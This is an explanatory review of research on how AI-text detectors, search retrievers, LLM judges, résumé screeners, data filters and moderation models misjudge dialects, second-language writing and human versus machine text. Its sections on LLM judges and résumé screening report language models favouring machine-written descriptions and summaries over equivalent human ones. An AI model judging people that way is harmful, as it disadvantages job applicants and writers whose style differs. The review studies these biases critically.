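Changing a text's formatting can change a detector's verdict, even if the words stay the same. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, compared four ways of scoring 1,882 Russian documents: a fixed formula based on features of the text, a trained classifier, a score from a language model's predictions, and a language model that judged the texts directly. In one test, removing the bold and italic markers changed which lines the software counted as headings and which as prose, and this turned a confident verdict of "machine" into "human".

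That change would help someone pass off machine text as human writing, but it also means an honest writer's result can depend on how a website exports a document. The same thing happened with the non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays.

Kirichenko also gave the same language models the same tasks with different instructions, from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Changing the instructions lowered the scores from three of the methods but raised those from the language model acting as judge. All of these texts were machine-generated, so authorship cannot explain the shifts.

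In the audit, Kirichenko also found that a program could perfectly separate the human documents from the machine ones in a typical test using only each document's source. A detector that picks up traces of the source, such as a website's layout, can therefore reach high accuracy in such a test without learning anything about authorship. It may fail on a school's essays, where human and machine texts arrive through the same website in the same format.

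### Current commercial detectors

Independent tests of the leading commercial detectors give much lower error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with a free detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model. The test used 1,992 excerpts from six genres, including news, novels, CVs and restaurant reviews. The free detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Pangram's false-positive rate was close to zero on medium and long texts, and the news site The Decoder reports that the rates for GPTZero and Originality.ai stayed at or below 1% on longer texts.

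Jabarian and Imas also considered an institution that would accept a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. According to Kirichenko, only one commercial detector could still catch machine text under that limit. A summary of the study published by the Chicago Booth business school reports that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 people wrote before ChatGPT was released. The passages were divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. The detectors also missed at most 0.7% of machine text from simple prompts, so they were not just labelling everything as human. They missed much more when a language model had imitated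 a particular author's style.

If the true error rate were above about 0.6%, finding no mistakes in 495 passages would be unlikely. The actual limit is somewhat higher, because each author contributed five passages and passages by the same person tend to resemble each other.

The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts, while other tools failed on every one. Originality.ai had a 3.8% false-positive rate in Epoch AI's test, so the same product can look safe or risky depending on the sample.

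A detector can have a low average false-positive rate and still wrongly flag a large share of a small group. If second-language writers made up 5% of the test sample, a detector that flagged 10% of them and nobody else would meet the strict 0.5% limit. Jabarian and Imas sorted human texts by genre, as did Epoch AI, so neither test gives much information about second-language writers or dialect speakers.

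### Which differences hold up?

In tests, detectors from early 2023 flagged more than half of second-language essays. Later tests have mostly found a smaller bias in the same direction. Plagramme, Desklib and most of the 16 systems in Stowe and colleagues' study flagged English learners more often than other writers. ETS's detectors, which were trained on the kind of essays they would judge, did not show this bias. Neither did detectors tested on Czech, where learners' mistakes made their writing less predictable instead of more. Someone who uses a general-purpose English detector should therefore expect a small bias against learners unless a test on similar writing has ruled it out.

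The risks from short texts and formal prose are better supported, because they appear in several languages and in detectors that work in different ways. Even commercial detectors have trouble with passages under 50 words. For formal prose, the results on Czech thesis abstracts agree with Smirnov's on English essays. But Plagramme's 4% and the near-perfect results on scientific writing in Epoch AI's test suggest that a well-trained detector can largely avoid the problem. The difference Chambers and Kelley found for autistic writers needs to be tested with a current detector and people whose diagnosis is known.

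Many of the worst failures are hard to explain by resemblance to machine text. A Kazakh passage does not look like English machine text, and TMR rated Kazakh human writing as more machine-like than Kazakh machine text. The rarity of human writing in a stream dominated by machine text does not explain these errors either, because none of these detectors learned what is normal from the texts it was checking. The detectors had never been prepared for Kazakh, and a classifier with only two labels must assign one even to a text unlike anything in its training data. The label can depend on an incidental feature such as length, so one detector may flag nearly everyone in an unfamiliar group while another flags nobody.

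## When do automated systems rank unusual human writing below machine text?

A detector can learn only what machine text looks like and label everything else as human, so that it doesn't have to guess about unfamiliar human writing. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) built AI-text detectors this way in *Human Texts Are Outliers*. They argue that machine texts cluster together because they come from a few similar language models, while human writing is too varied for any training sample to represent. These detectors protect writers with an unusual style by treating it as evidence of a human author, whereas spam, fraud and quality filters treat the same style as suspicious.

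### Human text as the outlier

Zeng and colleagues' main method, DeepSVDD, is a one-class model, which is an anomaly detector trained on examples of a single class. An encoder (here a small language model) converts each text x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The program averages the lists for all the machine texts to find their centre, c. With c held fixed, it then adjusts the encoder to make the average of

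‖φ(x) − c‖²

over the machine texts as small as possible, which packs them into a tight ball. To classify a new text, the program measures its distance from c and labels the text human if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The measured distances fit the idea that human text is more varied than machine text. On a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions), two machine texts from the DeepFake collection were 0.30 apart on average, and two human texts were 0.47 apart. In RAID, which includes texts altered to fool detectors, the averages were 0.19 for machine texts and 0.87 for human texts. A human text and a machine text in RAID were 0.79 apart on average, so human texts were, on average, closer to machine texts than to each other.

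These distances depend on the encoder. In DeepFake, human and machine texts were 1.60 apart on average. This is close to the maximum, which suggests that the encoder's training had already separated the two groups. The distance might be much smaller with a general-purpose encoder.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem about why ordinary two-class detectors can fail on unfamiliar human writing. It uses the classifier's loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If the training data underrepresent some kinds of human writing, there is a classifier whose loss on those data is within a small amount Δ of the best possible, but whose loss on real text exceeds the best possible by at least

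0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ

Here q is the human share of the texts, and D measures how far the training sample of human writing differs from what people really write. If one kind of writing makes up 10% of what people write but only 0.1% of the human training texts, D + 1 is about 10.8. When half of all texts are human (q = 0.5), the classifier's excess loss on real text is then about five times its excess loss in training, and the developer sees only the training loss.

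The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will produce it. It also doesn't guarantee that a one-class detector will do better, because text from a new language model with an unfamiliar style could fall outside the ball and pass as human.

The one-class approach did better in the experiments. DeepSVDD reached an AUROC of 98.3% on the DeepFake dataset, which contains text from 27 language models, compared with 89.0% for a two-class version. On text from language models not in its training data, DeepSVDD reached 93.4%.

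The model that reached 98.3% AUROC also used human texts in training to push the two groups apart, so it was not a pure one-class model. Without that step, AUROC was 93.8%. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the roles and made human text the normal class, AUROC fell to 69.6%. This comparison is their best evidence that machine text is much easier to enclose than human text.

### When an outlier is a suspect

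A fraud filter that also treated the average machine text as normal would rank most human texts as more suspicious than most machine texts. The greatest risk of being flagged would shift from people who write like a language model to people who write nothing like one.

A real filter would usually learn from a mix of human and machine text, so its centre would lie between the two groups. Suppose that machine texts average 0 on some scale and human texts average 10. If 90% of the texts are machine-generated, the centre is at 1, which is 9 away from the human average and 1 away from the machine average. If 10% are machine-generated, these distances are reversed.

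If human and machine text are equally varied, human text becomes the group farther from the centre once the machine share passes 50%. If human text is more varied, this happens at a lower machine share. For example, with a variance of 40 for human text and 20 for machine text, the average squared distance from the centre is greater for human text once the machine share passes 40%.

This example assumes that the filter's encoder separates human from machine text. An encoder built to recognise fraud might represent a text's subject but little of its style, in which case the share of machine text would make little difference.

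Even scores that weren't designed to detect machine text can rank human text as less normal. Researchers use membership inference to find out whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, often by measuring how well the model predicts it. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on these tests, compared human texts that a model had trained on with new machine texts that it had not. Many of the tests rated the machine texts as more familiar. When GPT-Neo, a small language model, wrote the machine texts, some scores ranked the human text as more familiar less than 10% of the time, while another did so 93% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how a program measures familiarity.

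### Search engines

Search engines already rank human text against machine text. Many use a dense retriever, a program that converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely they match the query. In 2024, Dai and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, mixed the two versions, and found that retrievers tended to rank the machine versions higher, which they called source bias.

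Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. For example, they tested a retriever called ANCE on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and relevant passages. ANCE's top result was a correct human passage for 15.3% of claims and a correct machine passage for 24.7%.

However, all the retrievers in this test had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Retrievers without such training did not consistently rank either kind of text higher. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division across 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked machine text higher on every collection, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically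 significant. Machine passages' share of the top five places, weighted towards the higher places, exceeded that of human passages by 1 to 34 percentage points. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one favoured human passages by 64 points on one collection.

Huang and colleagues controlled for length, because the machine passages were often shorter. The preference remained after they lengthened the machine passages.

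Retrievers may learn to treat fluent, predictable text as a sign of relevance. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity than the rest, and machine passages tend to have lower perplexity than human ones. A retriever that ranks predictable text higher for this reason will also rank machine text higher.

*Perplexity Trap*, a 2025 paper on source bias, also attributes retrievers' preference for machine text to its low perplexity, but the evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues found only a tiny correlation between perplexity and a retriever's scores (−0.02 to −0.03). Xion and Nejdl compared the human and machine versions of each passage and found that the version more predictable to the retriever ranked higher only about half the time. Low perplexity may simply accompany other features that raise a passage's score.

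Xion and Nejdl also varied the training data, so their experiment comes closest to directly testing this report's main question. The table shows how often the top result from one retriever, Contriever, was a correct passage from each source. NQ320K is a collection of questions people asked a search engine.

| Contriever's training | SciFact: human | SciFact: machine | NQ320K: human | NQ320K: machine |
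|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine passages from the same collection | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

On NQ320K, Contriever strongly favoured human text when trained on human passages and machine text when trained on machine passages. Training on machine passages also shifted the three other retrievers towards machine text on both collections, although one still favoured human text on NQ320K.

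The experiment tested machine shares of only 0% and 100%, so it cannot show whether the change is gradual or sudden near some threshold. It also measured how high human text ranks, not how often a filter rejects it. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) varied the machine share of training data in steps, but it measured model performance on tasks such as fact-checking. With 5,000 training examples, replacing the last 125 machine examples with human ones reliably improved performance. It is unclear whether anyone has varied the machine share in steps and counted how many human texts a filter rejects at each step.

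### Language models as judges

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether LLM judges (language models that score or choose among texts) favour things described in machine prose. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The models wrote the product descriptions from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human version, and the paper descriptions from the full text without its abstract. The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The researchers showed them each pair of descriptions in both orders.

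To control for quality, 13 human assistants made the same choices without knowing who or what had written each description. The table shows how often language models and people chose the item GPT-4 had described.

| Item | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the product descriptions, the models chose the machine version 66% of the time and people chose it 29% of the time. For films, models and people chose the machine version at almost the same rate. The human figures are rough because only six human assistants judged each kind of item. The film comparison is also less well controlled than the others, because the models that wrote the descriptions received only a title and year and could have included different plot details.

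In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the order of the descriptions, rather than their content, decided about 40% of pairs in a typical run. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this pulls the result towards 50% and makes any preference look weaker than it is.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing. After adjusting for the models' shared preference for each writer's text and each judge's general preference for machine text, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make an effect of more than about 4 points unlikely. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so they seem to share a preference for machine prose. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that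 measures how AI systems describe brands.

If each model favoured only its own text, a human writer rejected by one judge might do well with another. A preference shared by all the models would be worse for human writers, because changing the judge wouldn't help.

Most of these comparisons treat human writing as one group, so they don't show whether the most unusual writers fare worst. There is reason to expect that they do. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that LLM judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. That would favour people who write predictably over those who don't.

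Language models also judge some groups of people more harshly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports bias against writers of tweets in African American English, whether a model saw one tweet or compared two. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that a language model acting as a recruiter scored interview transcripts from India lower than those from the United Kingdom. Neither result involves machine text. Laurito and colleagues suspect that models prefer machine prose partly because it lacks the signs of a marginalised identity that some human writing carries, but they did not test this.

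### Résumé screening

Job applicants use language models to write résumés, and employers use language models to decide whom to interview. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this combination with 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots were common. Each of nine language models read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one of similar length. The model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, and chose the stronger.

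Eight of the nine models chose their own summary more often than the human one. Xu and colleagues then adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still favored the machine summary by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points corresponds to choosing the machine summary 91% of the time.

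As a second control for quality, human annotators compared human-written summaries with summaries by three of the models. Each model tended to choose its own summary even when the annotators had judged the human one better. Only three annotators were assigned to each model, and each annotator saw 30 pairs. The main result also held, though usually less strongly, when the models polished the applicants' summaries instead of writing new ones.

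In a simulation covering 24 occupations, Xu and colleagues gave a model ten résumés, a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five candidates, and had it choose four. Candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist with the machine-written version. The gap was widest in business occupations such as sales and accounting. A real employer wouldn't receive two versions of every application, so the size of the advantage in practice is uncertain.

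The models' choices mostly fit a shared preference for machine text, although Xu and colleagues call this self-preference. When the models compared summaries by different language models, their preferences were weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Small changes in presentation can also alter a model's decision even when the model has no consistent preference for machine text. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, including polished AI prose and the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. Language models scored each résumé separately. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the stronger of two candidates higher 78% of the time, but the results of 29.6% of its comparisons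 changed when both résumés switched to a new presentation.

Some of these reversals matter little because the candidates in a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, and a tiny change in score could reorder them. A reversal can also correct an earlier mistake. The results show that wording and layout affect who is chosen, but not that polished prose raises a candidate's chances.

### Is machine text simply better?

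Automated systems might rank machine text higher because it is clearer. Yu (2025) raised this objection to Laurito and colleagues' study in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, noting that human descriptions may be less polished even when their content is equivalent. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They also count a preference for machine text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds human readers' preference.

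By that standard, quality could explain much of the preference for machine text about papers and films. People also chose GPT-4's versions more than half the time, and the models' preference was only 17 points stronger for papers and 12 for films. The 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias* acknowledges that language models may write better abstracts. Quality is a much weaker explanation for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the gap between models and people was 53 points.

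The search results are stronger evidence against text quality as the explanation, because Xion and Nejdl kept the passages the same and changed only the retriever's training. One version of Contriever favored the human passages in NQ320K and another favored the machine ones, so the preference must have come at least partly from the training.

Changing a judge's instructions can also change its preference. Xu and colleagues told three models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary and to judge only the quality of its content. The gap in favour of machine text fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. The summaries had not changed, so their quality alone cannot explain the original gaps. But the instruction could also have made the models penalize polished writing too heavily, so the remaining gaps don't reliably measure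 quality either.

Some machine text is probably better than the human text it competes with, especially when a person writes in a hurry or without much practice. But a well-written advertisement is poor evidence of a good product. An automated system that chooses products or job candidates by their prose puts people who write differently at a disadvantage, whether or not the prose is good.

### Filters for training data

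Developers also rank human writing when they choose training data for language models. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes two common kinds of quality filter. One is a classifier that looks for documents similar to a reference set, such as Wikipedia or published books. The other uses a small language model trained on the reference set to measure each document's perplexity. The perplexity filter works like an anomaly detector that treats writing developers consider good as the norm. The survey notes that no reference set is likely to contain every kind of good writing.

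Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing such a filter favours in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and applied it to American high school newspapers, which let them compare the scores with data about each school's area. According to the summary in *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, filters of this kind favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups. Their scores also don't track other measures of quality, such as whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer Prize.

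The filter ranked some people's writing below other people's because its developers had chosen a narrow set of human texts as the norm. This result didn't involve machine text, but machine text that resembles an encyclopedia might pass such a filter more easily than a student's article.

Some newer filters, such as GneissWeb's, define quality partly by machine text and a language model's ratings. If the rating model has the preference for machine prose that Laurito and colleagues measured, a filter trained on its ratings could learn that preference and apply it to billions of documents. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a developer who checked only whether the filter kept well-written pages would not notice. A direct test would be to run human documents and machine rewrites with the same content through such a filter and compare how many of each it keeps.

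## Do moderation systems misjudge dialect and informal speech?

Toxicity classifiers, programs that score posts for abuse, have long flagged harmless posts in African American English. Newer systems built on language models still often mistake proud or affectionate uses of slurs for abuse. Researchers have measured these systems' errors on everyday dialect much less. There is even less evidence on systems trained on machine-generated text, and most of it concerns abuse they miss rather than harmless posts they flag.

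### How classifiers learned to treat dialect as abuse

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid annotators. In the smaller, of about 25,000 tweets, annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive if its vocabulary suggested African American English (correlation 0.42). A classifier trained on this collection wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in the variety associated with white Americans. For a classifier trained on the larger collection, the corresponding rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

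The problem was not visible in overall accuracy. The first classifier correctly labeled 94% of the tweets in African American English and 88% of the others. These figures are possible only if annotators had called at least 87% of the tweets in African American English offensive, so the classifier could score well on them by labeling nearly all of them offensive. The collectors had searched Twitter for words from a list of hate speech terms, which probably contributed to the high share of offensive labels.

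The annotators saw each tweet without knowing who wrote it or who it was for. Many phrases that are harmless among speakers of African American English look rude out of context. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as neutral. If annotators mark such phrases as offensive, a classifier trained on their labels learns that the dialect's vocabulary predicts abuse.

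Sap and colleagues tested how context affects annotators' labels on 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, annotators rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Missing context seems to explain some of the harsh labels, although some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

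The 46.3% may also be too low. Sap and colleagues counted a flag as wrong only if the annotators had called the tweet harmless. If the annotators and the classifier both misjudged a harmless tweet, the flag counted as correct.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern more widely. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier flagged 17% of the first group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear when they compared only tweets containing the same offensive word. Nobody had labelled the test tweets by hand, so the study shows unequal flagging but not how many of the flags were wrong.

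Neither of the errors that machine text could cause explains these results. The classifiers were not built to detect machine text, and dialect was, if anything, too common rather than too rare among the offensive examples they learned from. Dialect speakers were therefore at risk of being wrongly flagged well before machine text could have made their writing unusual, so a high rate of flags on their posts today does not by itself show that machine text has had this effect.

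### Dialect in newer systems

Recent tests still find that moderation programs treat dialects differently, though few of them measure wrongful flags directly. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used free classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Such ratios can exaggerate the practical effect, because a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.0088 would still fall below any ordinary threshold for flagging.

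Programs that label emotions also misjudge African American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the false-positive rate of one program, SpanEmo, was 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. The most accurate programs in the study labeled such texts as anger and disgust too often and as joy too rarely. A moderation system that uses anger as a warning sign could inherit this error.

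Language models can seem fair when race is mentioned openly and still be biased against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive views of African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. So a moderation system could pass a test on posts that mention Black people and still misjudge what Black people write.

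The bias can also enter while developers train a language model. They often steer the model towards replies that people prefer by using a second program, called a reward model, to score its replies. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American texts than for texts in the variety associated with white Americans, and often gave higher scores to the texts in the white-associated variety. This is indirect evidence about moderation, but it is relevant because platforms increasingly use language models as moderators.

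### Reclaimed slurs

Researchers testing guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, have focused more on reclaimed slurs. Members of the targeted group use these slurs among themselves, often with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 social media posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

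One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful, along with almost every derogatory use. It reacted to the slur itself, so its flags were no help in judging how the writer meant it. The other systems did better but still poorly. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only with detailed instructions. Agreement with the annotators was worst for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

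The comparison was somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic instructions to the models did not mention this. WildGuard was also built to check requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. There also isn't always a clear right answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found that members of the same community can disagree about whether a use is reclaimed.

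The detailed instructions defined reclaimed use and told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the group. This improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made two other models worse. Chance and Chang also gave ShieldGemma, another guard model, a policy that allowed reclaimed language. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer harmless posts but was at greater risk of missing abuse.

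Commercial moderation services also flag acceptable posts and miss hateful ones. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of these services. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech (posts that quote or mention hate to oppose it). They also missed hate speech in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

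### Other languages and scripts

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in 11 languages. They ran five free systems on test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences shared words or themes with hate speech, for example "We fought hard for queer rights." The hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or open insults. The table shows results for two guard models, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard.

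| Language | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged: PolyGuard | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard | Hate missed: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 63.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

The rates of wrongful flags are high because the sentences were chosen to be difficult, so these rates do not measure how often the models flag ordinary posts. The rates also vary little between languages. For both models, the gap between the most-flagged and least-flagged language was no larger than chance would produce. Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard flagged harmless Arabic most often, but that difference could be due to chance.

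The gaps in missed hate are much larger and are very unlikely to be due to chance. Hindi speakers often write informally in Latin script, and both models missed more hate in this form of Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in it. The models often failed to recognise abuse aimed at Hindi speakers, but someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that the models treated these speakers best.

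Larger guard models did not fix this for Arabic and Hindi. In those two languages, all three models had a 54% to 59% chance of ranking a hateful sentence above a harmless one. Across the other nine languages, the average chance was 65% for the smallest model and 81% for each of the larger two. Native speakers could tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each type) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

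Moderation systems have made some progress on reclaimed slurs. Four systems tested in 2021 wrongly flagged 60% to 82% of the harmless reclaimed uses in the English test set, and the smallest guard model flagged 52%. All three guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, so they may do worse here than at their intended task. Sabadin and colleagues are also connected with a company that builds the kind of system they recommend, which judges what a message does rather than which words it contains.

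Sabadin and colleagues describe error rates as largely unknown for code-switching, where people mix languages in a sentence or conversation. Their Arabic and Hindi results may understate the difficulties of smaller languages, because none of the 11 languages they tested has especially little training data. Some developers are building resources for languages with so little data. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained partly on text in ten African languages.

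### Do moderators trained on machine text fail on real posts?

Developers often train and test moderation systems on synthetic data, meaning text written by language models for that purpose. It is cheap and spares people from writing or collecting thousands of abusive messages. But a system that does well on synthetic abuse may not recognise the abuse that people write.

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, compared moderation systems on both kinds of text. The table gives F1 scores for the guard model Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. F1 combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

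| Test | Source of the text | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT HateCheck | Language model | About 0.92 | About 0.92 |
| HateCheck | Expert-written test sentences | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Ten combined collections | Mostly social media posts | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TweetEval, hate speech | Tweets | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| OffensiveLang | Language model | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Machlovi and colleagues suggest that the moderators had adapted too closely to the predictable grammar of synthetic text. The first four rows fit that explanation, but the last does not, since OffensiveLang is also synthetic and was the hardest test. It contains implicit abuse, so the subtlety of the abuse may matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. Training on human posts did not guarantee success either. The team's own moderator, SafePhi, was trained on more than 200,000 human-labelled items and scored 0.89 on similar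 ones, but only 0.53 on TweetEval's hate speech.

Some of the apparent failures are also doubtful. The benchmark counted it as an error when moderation systems passed the tweet "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" and one about police firing tear gas at a protest, because human annotators had labeled both unsafe. One of its ten collections draws on the tweets in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators' labels correlated with dialect. A system that stopped treating dialect as offensive could therefore score worse on this benchmark.

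Most of the paper's examples of failure are missed abuse, such as tweets that attack immigrants with phrases like "send them back" but contain no slurs. These examples are good evidence that moderators overlook indirect hostility, but they provide little evidence about whether moderators wrongly flag harmless human posts.

### A narrow vocabulary of insults

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested the effect of synthetic training data more directly. They trained programs to detoxify text by rewriting abusive sentences politely while keeping their meaning. Language models produced the abusive half of each training pair by adding insults to neutral sentences or negative reviews. The researchers compared these programs with one trained on abuse that people had written.

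All the programs trained on synthetic abuse had a lower combined score for politeness, meaning and fluency. The drop was 5% to 11% when the source sentences came from the same collection as the test, and 25% to 33% when they came from reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the losses to a narrow vocabulary. One language model used its most frequent swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. This probably explains some of the losses, but not the largest ones. One set of rewritten reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, yet the program trained on it scored 30% lower. The reviews differed from the test sentences, and the researchers note that adding insults often distorted the reviews' meaning.

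The programs trained on synthetic text also left more kinds of insult in their output, between 36 and 49 compared with 34. A moderation classifier trained on equally repetitive abuse would probably miss unfamiliar insults, but there is no obvious reason it would flag more harmless posts.

### When synthetic text causes wrongful flags

A classifier is more likely to flag harmless text wrongly when its harmless and harmful training examples differ in style. If every harmless example is in standard prose and many harmful ones contain slang, the classifier can learn to treat slang as a sign of harm. Earlier classifiers made the same mistake with dialect, but the cause then was annotators' misunderstanding rather than a language model's writing habits.

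*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two guard models from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. The developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier flagged harmless Chinese sentences such as "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. In response, the developers included both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

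According to the report, synthetic prompts also tend to have overly uniform grammar and unusually explicit requests, so a classifier can learn the quirks of generated text instead of the safety policy. To prevent this, the developers gave the language model a real prompt as a guide to length, tone and vocabulary, then had it write a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic in the same style. For example, a question about how to commit arson might be paired with one about how investigators recognise it, so that both contain the same alarming words and differ only in the writer's purpose.

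Translation created another problem, because language models turned slang and terse requests into polished sentences. The developers therefore instructed the model to identify the tone of each text before translating it, and to keep that tone. But they also required Hindi in its own script and ruled out Latin letters. This excluded a form of written Hindi that many people use, and the one on which Sabadin and colleagues found other guard models weakest.

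### When synthetic data helps

HaloGuard is also evidence that training on mostly synthetic data can work well. The smaller model had the best average F1 score (0.909) of the free guard models in the comparison, some of which were more than 30 times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers used 1.26 million examples, nearly two-thirds of them harmless. The comparison cannot show how much each precaution contributed, because the guard models differ in many other ways. All seven tests used prompts to chatbots, and none was designed to compare dialects.

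An earlier success is ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 statements that GPT-3 generated in 2022. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that training on it substantially improved the detection of implicit abuse. Toxic and benign statements were balanced across demographic groups, which should make a classifier less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. People also checked the labels and corrected some of the language model's mistakes. However, balancing the statements about each group does not ensure that the collection includes the ways members of those groups write.

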